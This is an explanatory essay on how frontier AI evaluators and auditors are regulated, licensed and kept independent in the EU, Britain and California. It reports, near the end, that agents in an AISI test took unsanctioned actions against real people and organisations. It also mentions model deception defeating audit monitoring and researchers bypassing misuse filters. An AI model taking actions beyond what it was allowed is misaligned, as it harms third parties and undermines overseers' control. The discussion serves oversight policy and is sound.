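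BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, which also sells assessments, asked legislators to restore several provisions so that notified bodies could examine the training and test data of AI in these products. The final law includes those provisions. More thorough checks mean more paid work for BSI, but the request was sound because an assessor that couldn't see the data would have trouble judging a diagnostic system.

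Under one new provision, the developer pays the assessor directly but doesn't choose it. Where a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, takes charge of any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission picks a notified body to act on its behalf and can withdraw the job if the work is poor. The same rules apply to systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. Because the developer doesn't award the next contract, the assessor has no incentive to please it. The provision will apply to few systems, however, because most listed uses need no outside assessment and it excludes AI in regulated products when a company builds that AI on its own model. It will therefore mainly matter for biometrics.

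### Should other AI auditors follow the same rules?

*AI Gatekeepers*, by the law professor Katja Langenbucher, proposes accreditation and independence rules for the law firms, accountants, start-ups and others that help companies show they comply with AI laws. The rules are modelled on those for notified bodies, a much narrower group. Langenbucher argues mainly against the alternative of strict liability, under which such a firm would pay for a failure even if it had been careful.

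Langenbucher argues that liability works in financial markets partly because auditors have established principles to follow and reputations to lose. AI auditors work with terms such as "fairness" and "explainability", which researchers still define in different ways. New firms also have little reputation to lose, so they have reason to please clients with generous certificates. Under strict liability, she expects AI auditors to protect themselves by checking more than is efficient. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences after a failure could have a similar effect.

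Langenbucher's objection to liability also weakens her own proposal. If experts can't agree on what a fair system is, an accreditation body will struggle to say who is competent to certify one. It can still check for consulting contracts and shared ownership, so the case for copying the EU's independence rules is stronger than the case for copying its competence rules. She would also require auditors to publish their methods in aggregate, which could help standards develop, and would have clients set up bodies like audit committees to deal with the auditor. She does not claim that notified bodies have always performed well, and one of them had certified the maker of the defective PIP breast implants.

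### General-purpose models

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office itself evaluate general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which notified bodies don't assess. The Office may do this to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can fine a developer that refuses access.

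*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Access can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and everything the developer's employees can use. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. Evaluators would then not have to depend on a developer's goodwill, a dependence that limited Apollo Research's work on Astra.

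Experts must declare their interests. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation treats these ties as factors to consider, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. However, Article 68 of the Act requires independence from every developer. A strict reading of that requirement would exclude many of the most experienced evaluators, since testing an unreleased model usually involves an agreement with its developer. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert but can't choose a replacement.

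Developers do choose the evaluators for routine testing before release. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets.

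The code also gives examples of suitable qualifications for members of evaluation teams: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, three years' work in the field, or having developed a widely used or peer-reviewed test for the risk. Creating such a test therefore counts as evidence of skill, although the creator may also have an interest in defending it.

Evaluators should get adequate time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Apollo had three days with Astra. The 20-day figure is only an example, so this doesn't prove a breach, but it shows how far practice can fall below the code's suggestion.

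The rule on external evaluators has two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other known reason to think it more dangerous. A cheaper, weaker version of an existing model might qualify, but a flagship that beats its predecessors at hacking is very unlikely to do so for cyber risk.

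The other exception applies if the developer searches early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, because the developer decides who is qualified and could offer terms that good evaluators would refuse.

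The think tank interface had called for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search, which is close to what the code now says. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. An official list would make it harder for a developer to claim that no suitable evaluator existed. The code relies instead on each developer's own judgement.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

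### Britain would start with individuals

Britain has no general law requiring AI audits, so the government has focused on the quality of a voluntary market. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, its term for measuring and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted. It finds the quality of their services unclear, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence.

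The government considered three remedies and chose to start by working towards professional certification or registration for the people who do the assessments. Registration here would be stricter than in California, because a professional register admits people only after assessing their skills and experience. The roadmap doesn't choose between certification and registration, and it says that creating a regulated profession immediately would be premature. A group of professional bodies and other organisations will first write a code of ethics and a skills framework.

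The government rejected certification of assessment methods for now. Methods are still changing, and an official mark could suggest that experts agree when they don't. Certification could also discourage firms from updating their methods, and small firms might not be able to afford it. The government also thinks it is too early to accredit whole firms, because their services vary so much that it is hard to write requirements that fit them all, and there are few standards to accredit them against. These arguments are even stronger for tests of dangerous capabilities, whose methods change faster than those for auditing a hiring tool, for example.

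BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for AI assurance professionals to be registered and now leads the work to professionalise the field, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. BCS has relevant experience, but it also sells certificates, so it has a financial interest in the outcome of that work.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, reached a similar position after interviewing 15 practitioners and experts. Their report, *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), recommends certifying individuals in separate "tracks". Assessing AI in finance requires different knowledge from assessing it on social media, so a single general certificate would reveal little about someone's ability to do either. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical,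 legal and risk-management skills, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should award the certificates.

They also doubted that one person could master all three skills and thought that teams did the work best. This seems to favour accrediting firms, because several certified individuals don't necessarily make a competent team. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that a firm seeking accreditation might have to show that its staff have all the skills between them. They also warn that certification is no "silver bullet". Their study is useful evidence of what practitioners think they need, but it can't show whether certified assessors find more faults.

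Their glossary defines an assessor as second-party if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and third-party only if it doesn't. Much of the work that the British and EU governments describe as third-party would be second-party under this definition.

### What an AI management certificate covers

According to the roadmap, one kind of accredited certification does have a near-term role: certification of a firm's management system. UKAS has been developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS assesses these bodies against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. That standard forbids certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems and requires anyone who has advised a company on its system to wait two years before auditing it.

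ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Their audit teams need to understand AI technology, its risks and how to assess its effects on people, as well as how to audit a management system. The certification body must also allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. These rules should keep out firms that only know how to audit other areas, such as office security. But the standard doesn't require auditors to be able to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

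Suppose Castor, the hypothetical developer, has a written procedure for cyber risk. Before each release, its staff must give the model 50 hacking challenges, with an hour for each, and a manager must approve the launch if the model solves fewer than 20. The latest model solves 12. The auditor reads the procedure, checks the records, interviews the manager and finds everything in order, so Castor deserves its certificate.

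The same model might break into a modern browser if it had 29 hours, as Astra did in OpenAI's laboratory. Nobody at Castor tested this, and the auditor's job was to check the process, not to attack a browser. A very good auditor might question the one-hour limit, but ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of every kind and has no pass mark for hacking, so Castor sets its own.

Timing is also a problem, because a frontier developer may release several models between checks on its management system. A management certificate normally lasts three years, with a check at least once a year. Someone still has to test each new model to learn what it can do. The certificate is some evidence that Castor keeps records, assigns responsibility and follows up on problems, and it might well make staff less likely to skip a test or lose a bad result.

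## The case for licensing evaluators

Even when someone tests each new model, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the test was done well. Suppose Castor needs a cyber test. Tern asks for six weeks, builds its own attack tools and spends most of the time trying to get the model to perform at its best. A cheaper rival runs a public benchmark for three days. Both firms report that they found no evidence that the model could carry out a serious attack without help. An expert could see the difference by reading both firms' working papers, but an insurer or customer who sees only the conclusions can't. If Castor hires the cheaper firm and nothing goes wrong for a year, nobody may learn that the test was poor.

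People who favour licensing doubt that the market will fix this by itself. Careful firms charge more, and clients that can't recognise careful work have little reason to pay for it. Clients also have good reason to avoid careful firms if they want a clean report. Shea Brown told Fathom that evaluators' LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing" but don't show whether they have ever done this kind of work. Fathom adds that available credentials often prove very little.

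A licence is supposed to help in two ways. Before a firm starts work, specialists check its methods on behalf of readers who can't. Afterwards, the firm has a reason to stay honest, because it could lose the licence. Suppose Tern expects its licence to bring in $10 million of profit over the coming years, and Castor offers it a job worth $600,000 in profit in return for a favourable report. Tern would lose money on average by accepting if officials had more than a 6% chance of finding out and revoking the licence. If the chance was only 2%, the licence would have to be worth more than $30 million to deter Tern. Licensing therefore deters biased reports only if officials inspect evaluators' work and the licence is worth keeping.

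### An overseer for the auditors

The case for licensing AI evaluators is based largely on older kinds of audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 audit schemes, mostly American, for things as different as children's toys, organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. In six of them, the company under audit chose and paid a third-party auditor, who always needed accreditation or some other official recognition. In four others, regulators sent public inspectors, and the comparison shows no such requirement. Lawmakers seem to have required accreditation to compensate for letting the client choose the auditor. AI evaluation doesn't follow this pattern, because developers choose most of their evaluators and nobody accredits them. However, the pattern shows only what lawmakers thought necessary, and they may have been wrong about what works.

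Raji and colleagues also describe a case without such a counterweight. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue controlled the scope, announced the results itself and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. A job applicant who saw the announcement would not have known what the auditor had been free to examine.

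Their remedy was an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would monitor auditors, set the scope and standards of their work and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also decide whether auditors must rotate between clients and whether they may sell those clients other services. The model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also earned consulting fees from it. Costanza-Chock and co-authors put the same concern into the title of their field scan of algorithmic auditing, *Who Audits the Auditors?*

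Raji and colleagues thought auditors needed more than oversight. They also saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Many later licensing proposals kept the oversight body but still let clients choose their auditors.

### How a regulatory market would work

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would give private firms a larger role. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In *Regulatory Markets* (2023; final version published in a law journal in 2026), they begin by arguing that legislatures can't write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that industry bodies can, but end up making political decisions, such as what counts as unfair discrimination, without answering to voters.

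In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation should achieve and licensed private firms work out how to achieve it. Hadfield and Clark call these firms private regulators, because they could write rules, monitor companies and, with the government's authority, collect fines. But their main worked example is a test that evaluators already run, in which they attack a model to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon.

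The government would first announce when it expected to issue licences and set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing firm. It would then appoint a group of experts and give them a general principle, for example that a firm's testing must justify high confidence that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to make it more useful to terrorists who want to produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" meant, and revise their view as methods improved. Firms would submit their testing methods, and the experts would license the firms whose methods met the principle.

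Each developer would choose a licensed firm, pay it and remain free to switch. The firms are meant to compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because every firm must meet the government's standard to get and keep a licence. The expert group would keep checking the firms' systems and results, perhaps often at first, and the government could attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. The threat to suspend or revoke a licence is credible only if developers can move quickly to another firm, so Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments might limit each firm's market share.

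The same firm could hold licences in several countries, even if each country sets its own standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms that check facial recognition systems for fairness, some by examining the training data, some by testing the results and one by asking a jury. A country that distrusts juries could refuse to license that last firm. A developer could avoid a separate inspection in each country by choosing a firm licensed everywhere the developer wants to sell. Governments would not need to agree on technical rules, which is useful because the United States and China are unlikely to do so.

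The plan works best where the government can observe the outcome. In Hadfield and Clark's example of self-driving cars, officials could count the accidents among the companies that each private regulator supervised. Catastrophes are much less informative because they are rare. Suppose that good testing would leave a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and lax testing would leave 2%. The chance of five quiet years would be about 95% with good testing and 90% with lax testing, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the two firms. The experts would have to judge the firms' methods instead, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments were supposed to be short of. They could get some direct evidence by giving every firm a model with a known hidden weakness and seeing which firms found it. Hadfield and Clark propose similar stress tests for firms that regulate drones, and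 admit that governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

### Fathom's version and the liability shield

The IVO model applies the same division of labour to verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in. Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to take part, whereas Fathom's model attracts them with a signal that customers trust and greater legal certainty. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has proposed a related scheme called private governance.

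Legal certainty was the most controversial part of Fathom's model when it reached California. Under the version of SB 813 that legislators considered in April 2025, the Attorney General would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", later called IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, certification would be a defence against a claim for damages, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

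The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The bill would have prevented the pedestrian's family from holding either the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis warns that this protection would give companies a reason not to look for dangers in a certified product, since knowing about a danger might help prove intent.

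The bill's author then agreed to weaken the shield. Certification would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The law that California enacted in 2026 gives developers even less protection, treating an audit only as relevant evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 bill, said courts could already do roughly that. Weakening the shield protects injured people, but it also gives companies less reason to volunteer for the assessments that an opt-in system depends on.

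The analysis also described Fathom, the outside group sponsoring the bill, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", meaning one of the certifiers. Fathom was thus promoting a market it hoped to enter, and it expected few competitors, having estimated that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were qualified. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier, and a coalition of opponents doubted whether anyone in the United States except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements.

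Fathom states that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the AI industry is paying for its campaign, but it doesn't address the committee's point, because a certifier would earn its income from fees, and a non-profit can want those too. This doesn't refute the argument for IVOs, but it is a reason to check whether any entry requirements Fathom supports are stricter than the work demands.

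### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis also warned of a "race to the bottom". If certifiers compete for clients and the clients want certificates, the certifier with the lowest standards has an advantage. Under the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence. The Attorney General could have revoked a designation, but the analysis questioned whether the office could monitor certifiers continuously, and the bill didn't specify how.

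Supporters answer that competition is harmless if the government sets and enforces a minimum standard. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may be tempted to help their clients cheat, but expect the threat of losing a licence to prevent this, provided the government measures results. They also think oversight could become easier, since officials might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Competitors would have a reason to report a firm that won business by cutting corners.

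This answer is reasonable for AI in hiring or banking, where there are many companies to supervise. It is weaker for the most capable models, because only a few developers make them. If there were six developers and five verifiers, the government would save little effort by supervising the verifiers instead. Each verifier would also depend on one or two clients, so losing one contract could ruin it. The government would also find it harder to revoke a verifier's license, since the remaining firms might not have the staff to take over a large developer's assessment partway through. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular type of AI.

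Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge past failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies approved investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them. Their other example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed years of underfunded supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration. The FRONTIER Act would provide the oversight that the rating agencies lacked, but it also shields IVOs from most lawsuits, so holding them accountable would depend almost entirely on whether the licensing office had the money and the will to revoke a licence. Hadfield and Clark say that their model can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate.

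### Four levels of assurance

A licence shows that a firm is competent, but not how thorough a particular evaluation was. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments would begin soon.

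| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Who may audit | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system with its filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that need skilled prompting; anything the developer hides | One organisation or a small team, with standard conflict-of-interest disclosures | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
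| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal records and staff | Secret systems or training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited organisations with cooling-off periods, varied income and disclosed terms | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
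| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Tern's cheap rival could write almost the same sentence, but readers would know from the label that the auditor had taken most of the developer's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor might have repeated the developer's own tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release procedure. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, well short of the few weeks an AAL-1 audit normally takes.

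Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of frontier AI reach at least AAL-1, and that the most advanced developers soon move up to AAL-2. One reason to go beyond AAL-1 is the risk of what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor might approve Castor's public chatbot without learning that its staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. Castor might also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. An auditor who tests only one model can't rule out any of these problems, so audits at the higher levels also cover the company's other systems, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

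The independence rules get stricter as the level rises. Accreditation first appears at AAL-2, along with a rule that the auditor not depend too heavily on one source of income. At AAL-3, the developer may no longer pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the full report and can inspect the audit. Brundage and colleagues favour accreditation, but they don't trust it to stop a paying client from influencing the most demanding audits.

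They also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not only check those a company has chosen. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Companies would then gain less by allowing only a brief look at a model.

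Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions for accrediting auditors. Organisations that work on AI evaluation would set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialist subjects, so an auditor could, for example, be qualified in biology without claiming to understand computer security. Policymakers would create a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would not amount to licensing unless a law also barred unaccredited firms from the work, and an auditor would need no accreditation at AAL-1.

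The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that advocates frontier AI auditing. Other contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could all expect more work if such audits became normal, and at the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim. Their experience makes the paper's account of what an auditor can and can't detect more believable. It gives less reason to trust the paper on who should qualify for accreditation, because existing evaluators would help design a programme that could exclude newcomers.

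### Anthropic's proposal

Developers have also begun to call for rules on evaluators. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes requiring large developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have to be free of major conflicts of interest. They would read the unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish a review in which they stated whether they disagreed with the report's main claims. The developer generally could not restrict what they published, except to protect confidential information.

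Anthropic is less definite about licensing, which it wants governments to explore. It suggests that evaluators should certify their independence to qualify, and disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. Its framework doesn't say whether an ordinary fee counts as a financial interest. But it recommends funding evaluators with government money or a pooled fund, so that they don't depend on any one developer. This suggests that Anthropic sees fees as a problem too.

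In its framework, Anthropic also warns of "evaluator shopping". Licensing would not stop this, because a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed firm. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that an agency might penalise a developer whose evaluator was unqualified, was not disinterested enough, or had too little time or access. This would give developers a reason to choose good evaluators even without licensing. In the longer term, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

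Anthropic would have to obey these rules, so it has an interest in their details. A commentary from Fudan University on a policy essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that his proposals overlap closely with the company's commercial interests. A large developer can afford an evaluation more easily than a small one, though the June framework would exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue unless they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. On liability, the framework would give developers less protection than the 2025 version of SB 813 offered. Complying with a federal regime would not give them immunity from state law, or even a presumption against liability.

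## The case for leaving evaluation open

Anthropic wants governments to explore licences for evaluators. Trade associations that speak for much of the technology industry think it is too early even for a register, because nobody has settled how to audit an AI system and few people can do it. People with no credentials and no client sometimes find serious flaws in AI systems, and independent researchers worry that a rule about who may test could stop them, even if standards improve.

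### Too early to license?

The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations made the argument about timing in a joint letter against AB 1405. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes the letter. The associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked comprehensive audit standards, robust rules on auditors' conduct, and enough resources for such complex work.

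Suppose Castor, a developer, hires two auditors to judge its misuse filter. One spends a month reading Castor's records and passes the filter, while the other spends the month attacking the filter and fails it. Without an agreed standard, a licensing office would have no fair basis for disciplining either auditor.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, made a similar case in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It saw no guarantee that the field would be ready by 2027, when the bill's requirements were then due to start. In *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it added that official designation could favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best. The British government had a similar reason for not yet certifying assessment methods.

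Both groups eventually want strict rules for auditors. The Chamber's coalition wants auditors to hold a certification that confirms their expertise, and to face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence. BSA complained that SB 813 did not require IVOs to have minimum experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation or independent validation of their methods. In the meantime, both groups favor alternatives that leave the developer in control. The coalition would encourage voluntary assessments, including self-assessments, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). BSA prefers impact assessments, which developers would carry out themselves.

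AB 1405 set rules for auditors without requiring any company to hire one, but the coalition also attacked it as a mandatory auditing regime. A companion bill, AB 1018, would have required audits of systems used in important decisions about people. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) opposed that bill as a "cost driver" for businesses of every size. That objection is to making companies buy audits and has little bearing on who should be allowed to perform them.

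Supporters of the California bills reply that waiting won't produce standards. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), wrote that AI auditing "needs structure and standards to grow". The Assembly committee concluded from the coalition's own letter that the main obstacle to independent oversight was the lack of a framework for who may audit and by what standards. Early versions of several California bills required audits, including SB 53, which became the state's frontier AI law, but by July 2026 the state had enacted no such requirement. BSA then argued that designating auditors was premature, partly because California had no general audit requirement, but if audits must also wait for qualified auditors, the state will never get either.

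This reply would be stronger if California's framework included someone to write the standards. The version of SB 813 that legislators considered in July 2026 would have created a commission to publish minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for safety. The Chamber objected that a seven-member commission couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other relevant field, whereas established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Legislators removed the commission and its standards in August, which BSA welcomed. The final law leaves the agency to identify standards that others have written. That may work for hiring software, but standards that take many years to write will struggle to keep up with tests for frontier models.

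Auditors can make up for some of this by disclosing how they work. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, recommended that evaluators disclose their methods when they lack agreed standards, so that others could evaluate them. AB 1405 requires auditors to publish their operating procedures but lets them redact trade secrets. Its start date also moved from 2027 to 2029, which gives the field two more years to mature.

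The lack of standards is a better argument against testing auditors' competence than against rules on their conflicts of interest. The same applies to Langenbucher's proposal in Europe.

### The supply of evaluators

California legislators also heard that there were too few qualified auditors. In response, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) states that many firms already exist, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and BABL AI, largely because New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of automated hiring tools. This is reasonable evidence that a legal requirement can create a supply of auditors, but it doesn't show how good they are.

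It is also weak evidence about frontier models. A firm that checks whether hiring software treats men and women alike may have nobody who can spend weeks trying to get a model to attack a browser. Fathom's estimate that only a handful of organisations could qualify under the 2025 version of SB 813 is probably a better guide to the market for frontier evaluation, though Fathom hoped to be one of them. If the number is that small, a rule that excludes even two or three competent evaluators will do noticeable harm.

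The risk of lawsuits could also keep some evaluators away. The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization reports a warning that auditors could be drawn into litigation as expert witnesses, or as co-defendants if someone challenges an audit as incomplete. A small group of researchers without a large firm's lawyers and insurance may decide that the work isn't worth the risk.

Running a register also costs the regulator money. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the Government Operations Agency estimated that the 2025 version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year for an online enrolment and complaints system, staff, maintenance and the coordination of enforcement. The range was wide because the cost depended on the system's complexity. The enacted version defines the reserved audits differently and gives the agency power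 to investigate, so its cost may differ.

The law allows the agency to charge registration fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. With 500 auditors, the fee would be $10,000. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of the most basic frontier audit at $300,000 to $600,000, so a specialist that did one such audit a year could lose up to a sixth of its revenue to the higher fee. The legislature could lower the fees by paying for part of the scheme from general taxation. These figures are for a register that doesn't test competence, and an office that examined every applicant's methods would probably cost more.

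### Who gains from entry rules?

The economic argument against licensing starts with the cost of qualifying. When entering a market becomes more expensive, some firms stay out, and the rest face less competition and can charge more. Fixed costs also hurt small firms most. Suppose qualifying costs a firm $200,000 a year in fees, paperwork and staff time. A specialist with four clients has to recover $50,000 from each, while an accounting firm with 100 clients needs only $2,000. The specialist might lose work to the accounting firm even if it is better at testing models.

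Separate state schemes would multiply the cost. TechNet pointed out that Ohio was considering its own IVO proposal and Connecticut a pilot programme. A firm with clients across the country might have to qualify several times, and a large firm can spread that cost more easily too.

Economists have measured how licensing affects supply and prices in other occupations, but nobody can yet measure those effects under AB 1405, which doesn't take effect until 2029. Its text suggests that it won't shut out many firms, because the registration form requires little that a competent firm wouldn't already have. Unless the fee is high, the law should have only a modest effect on supply and prices.

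The text offers more support for the prediction that accounting firms will benefit. In 2025 the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, complained that the bill would create inconsistent rules on who could perform audits and how, and overlapping responsibility for overseeing them. The enacted version requires accountants to register like everyone else, but they follow their profession's rules and answer to the Board.

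The special treatment of accountants also covers future rules. According to the text on CalMatters, the agency may adopt additional standards of independence, competence and conduct for registered auditors, but accountants satisfy the duty to follow them by complying with their profession's code. On a plain reading, the agency could tighten the rules for Tern, the hypothetical testing firm, without tightening them for an accounting firm competing for the same audit.

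This may not make accountants' audits any worse. The profession has detailed rules on independence, and an accountant who breaks them can lose the right to practise accountancy as well as a place on the AI register. Accounting firms' main advantage is probably lower cost, because they already have the staff and procedures to comply with those rules, while a small testing firm must learn the state's list and keep up with additions to it. BSA's proposed requirements for IVOs would favour established firms more strongly, since a newcomer can't show a record of comparable work.

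### Testing without permission

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping tool tended to favour white faces over Black ones, and women over men. Anyone could check by posting a picture of two people and seeing which one appeared in the preview. Twitter then ran its own study, which confirmed the bias, and Rumman Chowdhury, who worked there at the time, published the results.

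In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether offenders will commit more crimes. It reported that the tool rated Black defendants as riskier than white defendants, even after allowing for factors such as age and prior crimes. The tool's maker disputed this, but ProPublica had explained its method, so other researchers could check the work and argue about what fairness required.

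Readers could repeat the Twitter users' test, so they didn't need to know whether those users were competent. The same is usually true when someone reports a specific flaw. If a researcher claims that a certain sentence switches off Castor's misuse filter, Castor can check by typing it in. But to confirm a report that a model has no dangerous capabilities, someone would have to redo most of the evaluation. The argument for licensing is therefore much stronger for evaluators who give assurances than for those who report flaws.

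People who look for flaws in AI systems already face obstacles, even where no licence is needed. Safety researchers have to try to make a model misbehave, which developers' terms of service often forbid (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). Developers can respond by closing researchers' accounts or threatening legal action, and fear of this leads some researchers to avoid such work or not publish it. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and co-authors consider these inadequate, partly because they aren't independent of the companies.

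Longpre and co-authors propose that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research that follows its vulnerability disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such research. Someone still has to distinguish researchers from criminals posing as researchers, and if the developer decides, it can treat an embarrassing finding as bad faith. Longpre and co-authors suggest that developers could delegate the vetting to universities or other trusted bodies. That would be a mild form of accreditation, although it would only decide who gets protection.

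A safe harbour also needs limits on how people test. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test, and agents run by a volunteer with fewer precautions could do the same. A promise from Castor not to sue wouldn't help a stranger whose computer the test damaged, and it wouldn't bind prosecutors.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, addresses what should happen after someone finds a flaw. It borrows from software security, where researchers commonly report a weakness privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, agreed rules of engagement for researchers, and disclosure programmes, run by developers, that cover a broad range of flaws and include legal safe harbours. It also calls for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone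 affected, because the same trick often works on several companies' models. A researcher who got past Castor's filter could then file one report that would also reach Castor's competitors.

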